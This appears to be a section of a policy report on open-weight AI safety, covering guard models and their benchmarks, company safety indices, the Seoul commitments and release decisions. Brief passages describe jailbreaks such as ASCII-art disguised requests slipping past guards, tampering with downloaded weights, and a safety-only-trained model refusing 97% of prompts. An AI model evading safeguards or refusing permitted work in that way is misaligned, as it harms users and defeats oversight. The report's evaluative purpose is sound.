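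When a developer publishes no safety results, outside researchers can't always produce their own. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer a legal "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test safeguards in good faith. A few put legal or technical obstacles in the way of such testing.

### Two indices of companies

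Neither of the best-known public indices measures the safety of an open model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much a company discloses about its flagship model. Its 100 indicators cover subjects from training data and computing power to the model's effects on users. A company could therefore score highly by honestly describing a dangerous model.

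In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, far above any other developer in the survey by Casper and colleagues. Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Meta and much higher than Mistral, so the developers don't divide simply into open Western companies and secretive Chinese ones. The scores for Google and OpenAI reflect their closed flagship models, so they can't be used to compare Gemma or gpt-oss with Qwen.

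The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades whole companies in areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and planning for much more powerful AI. In December 2025 the panel gave OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D each, and Alibaba a D-.

OpenAI and Google earned their grades largely for how they manage closed models and for company-wide policies. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, received the same grade as two Chinese competitors. Those three companies are more comparable, though the grades still assess the companies and not their models. Both editions predate GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, and neither included Moonshot.

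## Guard models released alongside open weights

Alibaba had already published Qwen3Guard, a guard model that did better than Meta's and Google's in independent tests, when it received a D- in the AI Safety Index, the lowest grade of the six companies compared above. A company that builds a product on open weights can use such a guard to replace some of the filtering that closed services do on their own servers.

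### From text to decision

The deployer, meaning the company that runs the product, sets up four steps:

1. Its software sends the guard a piece of text, which may be a user's prompt, the main model's answer or both.
2. The guard compares the text with a set of rules, either a fixed list of harm categories that it learned in training or a policy that the deployer wrote.
3. The guard returns a label, often with the category of harm, or a score between 0 and 1.
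4. The deployer's software acts on the result by passing the text on, blocking it, showing a warning or calling in a human reviewer.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a typical guard with fixed categories. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* explains that the model checks text against a list of 14 hazards from the industry group MLCommons and answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* adds that a deployer can use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe.

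Mistral's Shieldstral works in a similar way but answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the model produces a raw number for "yes" and another for "no", and the score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). If the numbers are 2 and 1, the score is 0.73, so a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would block the text and one with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it.

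A stricter threshold is a lower one, and it has a drawback. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and its operator tries two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful messages caught, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless messages blocked, out of 9,900 | 99 | 396 |
| Share of blocked messages that were harmless | 55% | 81% |
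| F1 score | 57% | 32% |

The stricter setting catches 15 more harmful messages but blocks 297 more harmless ones, or about 20 for each additional harmful message caught. That might be acceptable in a homework app for children, but probably not in a tool for security researchers. The last row shows F1, the measure that most guard model papers report. It combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 falls sharply in this example even though the guard misses fewer harmful messages, so a deployer can't tell from a high F1 score how much harm gets through.

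### Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's guard model, which comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. Each size has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen takes a complete prompt or answer and reports its severity, its category and, for answers, whether the main model refused. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token while the main model is still writing, so the deployer can cut off an answer partway through. It raises an alarm only after flagging two tokens in a row, so that a single stray label doesn't stop a harmless answer.

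To train the streaming version, the team had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut each answer off after every token and had several models continue it. A token marked the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large Qwen model, given only the text so far, also judged it unsafe. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the guard first raised an alarm in the sentence that human annotators had chosen as the start of the harm. It did worse when the text included a model's rambling private reasoning, catching the problem within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases. On the standard benchmarks, the streaming version scores about two points below the version that judges whole texts.

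Qwen3Guard's most distinctive feature is a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. Deployers can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find examples, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one on half of the data, had both label the other half, then repeated the process with the halves swapped. The team labeled texts controversial when the two models disagreed.

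The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. The team wrote pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team got harmful answers from models without it. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the team checked this labelling method against a small human-labelled set.

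The nine harm categories are violence, non-violent crime (including hacking), sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, copyright violation, jailbreak attempts and "Politically Sensitive Topics". Biological and chemical weapons have no category of their own and would presumably count as violence.

The political category is defined more narrowly than its name suggests. It covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or cause social harm. What the category covers in practice depends largely on who decides what is untrue. Alibaba tested it on its own Chinese-language dataset, in which 862 of 1,412 prompts count as harmful. Qwen3Guard's largest model had an F1 score of 88.6%, compared with 48.3% for the best competitor and 18.9% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. A gap this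 large probably reflects different ideas of what is harmful more than different levels of skill. Deployers outside China can ignore political flags, because the guard labels each one with its category.

### Reading Alibaba's scores

The political set also inflates Alibaba's results for Chinese. Across three sets of Chinese prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 85.1% and its closest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, 68.4%. Without the political set, Qwen3Guard's lead shrinks from about 17 points to 5.

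The English average for prompts has a different problem, which is that Zhao and colleagues counted whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. This gives the largest model 90.0%, against 87.0% for PolyGuard-Qwen. The two modes' scores differ widely on some benchmarks. On ToxicChat, the model scores 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode, while on Aegis strict mode is ahead by 15 points. A deployer has to pick a mode before knowing which messages will arrive, and in either mode alone the model averages about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen.

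Qwen3Guard's lead in judging English answers is more solid. Its largest model averages 83.6% in strict mode alone, compared with 79.9% for WildGuard, the next best guard.

### Fixed categories or the deployer's own rules

The benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma as guards with fixed categories. Deployers can adjust how strict these guards are but can't easily add a rule. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of categories can suit everyone, because the same content may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

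With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and with Shieldstral, the deployer writes the rules in ordinary language and can change them without retraining the model. OpenAI's guard reasons through the policy before it gives a label, and the deployer can read that reasoning. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing guard, notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, which means more work for the deployer. OpenAI's guard is also slow. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers on its own services to decide which content needs this kind of check. It adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

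Shieldstral is much smaller. Mistral trained it on about 54 million examples, including texts that a language model had rewritten to break one rule but not a similar one. This should help it apply rules that were not in its training data. In one example from the test set, the guard is asked whether a description of a kidnapping contains physical harm, and the correct answer is "no". Shieldstral answers one question at a time, so checking a message against ten separate rules takes ten runs, although a deployer can also ask one broad question that lists several harms.

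### Independent tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison, evaluating 33 systems from 17 developers. Its prompt test has 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The last column below gives the share of harmful requests that each guard caught.

| Guard model | Sizes (parameters) | Rules | Languages | Licence | Caught by the size tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
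| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Fixed | 119 | Apache 2.0 | 94.9% strict, 82.3% loose (8 billion) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | 20 and 120 billion | Deployer's | 14 tested, in chat only | Apache 2.0 | 89.0% (20 billion) |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | 12 billion | Fixed | Eight in version 3 | Llama 4 Community License | 70.4% |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Fixed | English | Gemma terms | 18.3% (2 billion) |
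| Shieldstral (Mistral, 2026) | 3 billion | Deployer's | 12 | Apache 2.0 | Not tested |

Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate of the systems tested, and even its 0.6-billion-parameter version caught 92.7% in strict mode. Google's poor result is less serious than it appears because ShieldGemma's text models date from 2024 and Waibl and colleagues tested only the smallest. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the instructions the testers gave it.

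Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but the test set excluded borderline prompts by design, which a strict guard is most likely to block by mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a harder set of 1,445 prompts that included many kinds of attack. Qwen3Guard's largest model again came first, with 85.3% of its labels correct. It caught 82% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged almost 9% of the harmless ones. The Llama Guard models hardly ever blocked a harmless prompt, but they caught no more than 22% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter model got 54.7% of its labels right, fewer than the 2-billion-parameter version.

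Even these results may be optimistic, because test prompts often come from public datasets that a guard's developer could have used in training. Zhao and colleagues also warn that targeted attacks may get past Qwen3Guard more easily than the benchmarks suggest. In a jailbreak test by Waibl and colleagues, which didn't include Qwen3Guard, the typical system caught only about 12% of harmful requests disguised as ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters).

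The best available scores for Shieldstral come from Mistral, its developer. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports that Shieldstral scored 88.1% on WildGuardTest, a common set of English prompts, and Qwen3Guard scored 88.2%, both far ahead of Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. On one multilingual set of prompts, Shieldstral scored 70.3%, well below gpt-oss-safeguard (83.9%) and a guard from NVIDIA (86.1%). Mistral averaged the scores of Qwen3Guard's two modes, which is fairer than choosing the better one each time.

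A deployer may not need a dedicated guard model. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's general-purpose open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% of harmful requests when given a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not. That rate was not statistically different from Qwen3Guard's, but gpt-oss-120b took almost four times as long per prompt.

### What a guard model shows about its maker

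Qwen3Guard is good evidence that Alibaba does serious safety work. The company had to define harms, collect more than a million examples and test the result in many languages, and it released the guard for free under a licence that lets competitors use it. A survey of Qwen's model cards could easily miss this work, which counts against any claim that Chinese developers don't work on safety. Waibl and colleagues found that the guard added a delay of about a fifth of a second per prompt and cost less than a cent per thousand prompts when processed in batches.

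Alibaba also has a business reason to build a guard model, since Alibaba Cloud can offer it to customers to help them meet China's monitoring rules. The model's political category and its emphasis on content over dangerous capabilities both fit this explanation.

In an experiment, Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard to train a main model, the small Qwen3-4B, to give answers that the guard classified as safe. Rewarding safety alone produced a model that refused 97% of the test prompts, most of which were harmful. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers rose from the original model's 65% to 98% and refusals fell from 13% to 5%, as measured by a different guard model. Under a stricter assessment by a large Qwen model, the share of safe answers rose from 48% to 87%. These figures are for the model without its reasoning mode. The effect of this training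 is part of the main model's weights, whereas the guard is a separate model.

None of this shows how dangerous Alibaba's main models are. A guard model can recognise a question about growing a pathogen even if nobody has tested whether Qwen3.8-27B can answer it correctly. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in *BELLS-O*. That is useful to a company running a chatbot, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the model without the guard.

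OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard covers how the guard model handled harmful requests and jailbreaks, which OpenAI tested in case someone used it as a chatbot. OpenAI also concluded that its worst-case study of gpt-oss still applied, because the guard's training had added no biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI has published more about the misuse of this guard model than Moonshot's model card contains about the misuse of Kimi K3.

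### Other Chinese developers

Alibaba was the only Chinese developer among the 17 in *BELLS-O*. *TRACE* lists a second Chinese guard, YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026 in versions with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Unlike Qwen3Guard, it explains its verdicts and accepts the deployer's own categories. But it is built on Qwen3 and appears to come from another team at Alibaba, so it may not add a second Chinese developer.

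The broadest independent comparison includes no guard model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. These developers may have internal guard models, like the risk control system around DeepSeek's own R1 service, but those don't come with the weights.

The lack of a guard model matters less than the lack of a safety assessment, because guards are largely interchangeable. A company that deploys Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 can put Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral in front of it without help from Moonshot or Z.ai. But to write a good policy for Shieldstral, the company needs to know which harmful tasks the main model is good at. Moonshot and Z.ai are better placed to find that out than their customers.

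## The Seoul commitments and who kept them

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess the severe harms their models could cause and to publish how they would respond. Nobody can enforce the commitments, but they set the same standard for Chinese and Western developers and included a deadline, so outsiders can check who met it.

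### What the companies promised

The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. The first four matter most for a release decision:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should consider how well safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain the choice, and monitor how close each model comes.
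3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other four commitments require companies to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources, report publicly on what they have done, and explain how outsiders are involved. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should share these with trusted parties such as their home government.

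The companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to show how they were meeting the Seoul commitments.

The signatories wrote the text with closed models in mind. It mentions model weights only in a call for security controls on "unreleased" weights, and has no clause about publishing them. But tampering is a foreseeable misuse of any downloadable model, so an open-weight developer that assesses only the untouched version, with its refusals intact, has left out part of what it promised to assess under the first commitment.

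The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no such model. That argument looks weak for Z.ai, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, although closed models were ahead. It looks weaker still for MiniMax, a Chinese developer that signed later and advertises its open-weight M3 as better than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. The promise to publish a framework also had a fixed date, regardless of how a company's latest model ranked.

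### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, all of which publish open-weight models. The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached several before the summit, and that the companies' absence didn't necessarily show a lack of interest.

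MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American companies, NVIDIA and Magic, joined on February 7, 2025. That brought the total to 20. The deadline was the Paris summit the following week, so these four had only days to meet it, while Z.ai had had almost nine months.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot is not among the original or later signatories either. These three companies can't have broken commitments they didn't make, which creates an awkward incentive not to sign. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has a framework, but only Z.ai has a broken commitment on its record, because it signed.

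### Who had published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. The count doesn't separate companies that met the deadline from those that were a few weeks late. An updated version in December 2025 also counted twelve, so none of the missing signatories had published a framework in the intervening nine months.

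METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated online list, names six signatories that had published no safety policy: Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not written a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

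The table shows the record of the best-known open-weight developers, including three that did not sign.

| Developer | Signed | Safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | May 2024 | None of its own; a joint document with Concordia AI in November 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None found |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None found |
| Alibaba | No | None |
| DeepSeek | No | None |
| Moonshot | No | None in METR's list |
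| OpenAI | May 2024 | Published |
| Google | May 2024 | Published |
| Meta | May 2024 | Published |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Published |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Published |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices only |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None |

Ten of the 13 American, Canadian and French signatories had published a framework by March 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. If the six companies without a framework had been picked at random from these 16, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among them would have been less than 4%. That suggests a real difference, but nationality may not be the cause. Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute all publish open weights, and all are much smaller than Google or Microsoft. A small company has fewer people to write a framework. A company whose business depends on open releases also has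 more to lose from a framework that might require it to keep a model private.

NVIDIA and Meta show that publishing open weights doesn't prevent a company from writing a framework. NVIDIA joined the Seoul commitments on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI and had published its framework by March. But both American companies are very large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of nationality.

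Mistral shows most clearly that failure to keep the Seoul commitments is not just a Chinese problem. The company, based in the European Union, was an original signatory but still had not published a framework two years later. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies for overall safety. The Institute recommended that Mistral engage seriously with existential safety, saying that the company's leaders consistently downplay severe risks and sometimes dismiss them.

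The institute's panel gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, although none of the four had such a framework. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. But DeepSeek and Alibaba work under the same rules, so regulation alone can't explain why their grades differ.

### Z.ai and MiniMax since Paris

Z.ai has done more than the other Chinese signatories to show that it takes safety seriously. When it signed the Seoul commitments, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures". He later signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute found no other chief executive among the nine companies it reviewed who had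 signed the statement.

Z.ai was also one of five companies, out of nine, that completed the institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute credits Z.ai with some useful preparations for handling incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally, and calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

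Z.ai went for a long time without publishing a safety framework. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, the institute still found no published framework and gave Z.ai an F for existential safety. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 without a framework, as The Next Web confirmed. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, but the company had published no threshold that outsiders could use to assess that decision.

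Z.ai has come closest to keeping its promise with the framework for open-weight models that three of its contributors wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. The framework deserves more credit than a general statement of principles, and it covers tampering and the filtering of training data, which the Seoul text doesn't. But under the Seoul commitments, a company agrees to set its own thresholds, describe the process it intends to follow and name responsibilities inside the company, and a joint research document doesn't bind Z.ai to do any of these.

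There is less evidence that MiniMax and 01.AI kept their commitments. METR's December 2025 count included neither, and MiniMax doesn't appear to have published a framework since. The transparency section of MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page links to a summary of M3's training data, which European law requires. Such a summary describes where a company got its text and images, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the company would keep a model private.

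### How OpenAI, Google and Meta treat open weights

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the Paris summit. The table describes the versions in force when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence.

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) |
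| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| How it identifies severe harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Main foreseeable paths from a model's capabilities to severe harm | Plausible catastrophes that need general-purpose AI and are immediate or can't be remedied |
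| A weakness the institute identifies | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who can halt a deployment without executives' agreement | No mechanism for auditing the framework |

Meta's framework explicitly covers open weights. For each frontier system, Meta sets out in advance the capabilities it expects and whether it plans "internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment, closed release, or open release". Meta also picks comparable models to track the new one against during development. Staff who follow this procedure know early that they may publish the weights, so they have time to change the training data or plan tests of the model after it has been tampered with. Listing open release as an option doesn't show that it must meet a stricter standard than closed release.

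Meta also considers only "net-new" catastrophes, which nobody could currently bring about in the way described without general-purpose AI. As worded, the baseline is a world without such AI. When OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss, it compared the model with the open models people could already download, which is an easier test to pass when those models are capable.

OpenAI defines severe harm by outcomes, so the definition applies whether an attacker used an API or a downloaded file. The safeguards differ, because OpenAI can't rely on monitoring or account bans to keep a downloaded copy below its threshold. For gpt-oss, it therefore assessed whether a version someone had tampered with would reach the framework's "High" level. That was a sound way to apply a general framework to open weights, and it would be useful if OpenAI required this assessment for every open release.

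According to the Future of Life Institute, Google considers its models' "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances" when it identifies risks. This wording is broad enough to cover releasing weights, since users can do things with a downloaded Gemma model that they can't do with hosted Gemini, but Google can decide how much that should count. Google also aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Such a warning can still help after a hosted model launches, because Google can restrict access, but for an open-weight model it would have to come before the release to prevent any downloads.

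The revisions have added detail in some places and weakened promises in others. Google has added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally. Meta's 2025 framework covered less, and the company now also promises to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave and evaluations of whether it does. By June 2026 it hadn't published the specification for Muse Spark. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a new name for the framework or a further revision of it.

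More seriously, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so revising a framework isn't in itself a breach. But the promise not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition. A company that released such a model because a rival already had would break that promise, unless it could show that the rival's release had reduced the extra harm its own model could do.

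Such an exception would be especially hard to limit for open-weight models, because each release would give the next company an excuse to release its own.

The institute could identify the weakened pledges because the companies had written them down. It couldn't do the same for Mistral or Z.ai.

### China's version

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul commitments, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. By Singer's count, this added 16 companies to those with some public promise on AI safety, since Z.ai had already signed in Seoul.

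Parts of the two texts are nearly identical. Both sets of companies promise to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to give someone inside the company responsibility for safety. Singer thinks the similarities suggest that the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Seoul text. He argues that China often prepares to join an international effort by first creating a domestic version in its own political vocabulary.

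The Chinese commitments include more than the Seoul text on securing data and infrastructure. They also have a specific line on taking appropriate safety measures in open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. The sixth commitment, the closest to the concerns of Western frameworks, is to strengthen companies' assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The second is to prioritise tests of general reasoning and of performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

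The Chinese text lacks the central element of the Seoul text, a threshold beyond which a company won't develop or release a model. Without one, a company could test a model for help with biological weapons, find that it helps a great deal, publish the weights and still have done the assessment it promised. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

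There is little evidence that signatories have followed through on the commitments. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest version to July 2025 and notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not published their own accompanying frameworks. CAICT's voluntary testing programme fits the aims of the commitments, but its results are mostly anonymous and rarely show how a particular signatory performed.

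DeepSeek's record is mixed. Nine months after signing, it reported safety results for R1 in *Nature*, which was the kind of disclosure it had promised, but its 2026 report on V4 contains no comparable results. The commitments set no deadline for publication.

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. MiniMax and 01.AI did join. Singer also noted that earlier pledges by the industry alliance behind the December 2024 text had become the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the text could matter more as a draft of future regulation than as a promise.

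### Where the law now asks for similar documents

European and American law has begun to make parts of the Seoul commitments legally binding. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including developers based in China.

Article 53 of the Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that other companies must give to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, so uploading the weights is not enough. Models with restrictive commercial terms, such as Muse Spark Open, may not qualify.

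The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. These requirements are much closer to the Seoul commitments than the Act's basic duties are.

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on safety, transparency and copyright to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. The IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, announced the first full list of signatories in August 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

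For developers of systemic-risk models, the code's safety chapter covers much of what a frontier safety framework does. Developers must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also describe how each risk could lead to harm and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

Among the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have taken no public position.

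Whether a company signed the EU code is a poor guide to what it publishes. Meta refused to sign but has a detailed public framework, while Mistral signed and has not published one. The code mainly requires companies to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries only where needed, so Mistral may have given regulators a document that its users can't see. That would help regulators but would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish a framework.

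California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts more weight on publication. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law has no exemption for open weights. However, its revenue test could exclude a start-up with a very large model, and California would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign company whose only local activity was uploading model weights.

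Both sets of rules also require companies to report incidents. The EU code gives them two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, sets a general limit of 72 hours. Some voluntary frameworks lack such a requirement. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

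Incident reporting works less well for open weights. One of California's four kinds of critical incident is a breach in which someone steals or alters a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed, but people don't need to steal weights they can download for free. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which could include an attack using an open model. The developer can report such an attack only if it finds out, and it has no logs from copies running on other people's servers.

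MiniMax provides a small test of whether legal duties achieve more than promises. It doesn't seem to have published the framework it promised when it joined the Seoul commitments in 2025, but it did publish a training data summary for its M3 model and cited the article of the AI Act that requires one. MiniMax released M3 on June 1, 2026, and last updated the summary on July 22.

AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) graded the summary two weeks later, giving it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary mostly follows the official template, but it omits the websites MiniMax collected text from and some of the large public datasets it used. It is little help in working out whether M3 learned from dangerous biology papers. Still, it gives outsiders more than MiniMax has given them on severe risks, where the company made only a voluntary promise.

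## How safety testing affected release decisions

A promise to withhold a dangerous model means little unless the company is willing to delay a release. In four open-weight releases, the developer had, or said it had, a safety reason to wait. All four companies eventually published the weights.

| | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Muse Spark Open (Meta) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
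| Weights released | August 5, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
| Wait | 25 days after OpenAI announced a safety delay | 11 days after the hosted launch | 14 days after the launch | About six months after the closed Muse Spark |
| Named outside testers before release | SecureBio | UK AISI and CAISI | None for the safety review | None known |
| Reported safety changes during the wait | None | None | Stronger safeguards | Additional safety training |
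| Results of the developer's safety review | Published with the weights | None published | None published | Full report promised for later |

How long a developer waits before releasing a model's weights is a poor measure of its caution. OpenAI postponed a release it had planned for the following week, while Moonshot and Z.ai announced the wait when they launched their models. Meta's six-month wait includes the time it took to decide whether to publish the model.

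### OpenAI's postponement

OpenAI delayed its open model twice in the summer of 2025, and only the second delay was about safety. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On July 11, he postponed it again without setting a new date, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

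Altman didn't say in his post whether a worrying result had prompted the delay. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want more time, since Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day and people would compare gpt-oss with it. There is no good evidence that this influenced the decision.

The release review centred on the worst-case study, in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine the study's method. According to the gpt-oss model card, these reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Outsiders therefore had some influence on the tests before OpenAI released the weights.

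OpenAI had also defined "High" capability in its framework in April, before the delay, so readers know what kind of result should have stopped the release. Because the tampered model stayed below that level, it is unknown from this case whether OpenAI would have stopped the release if the model had reached it.

OpenAI doesn't report changing the weights because of the review, so as far as the public record shows, the delay produced better evidence about gpt-oss but did not make the model safer. After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but the findings could improve only later models.

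### Kimi K3 and the government assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own services on July 16, 2026, and announced a late-July release of the weights before British and American testers published their results on July 23. It released the weights on July 27.

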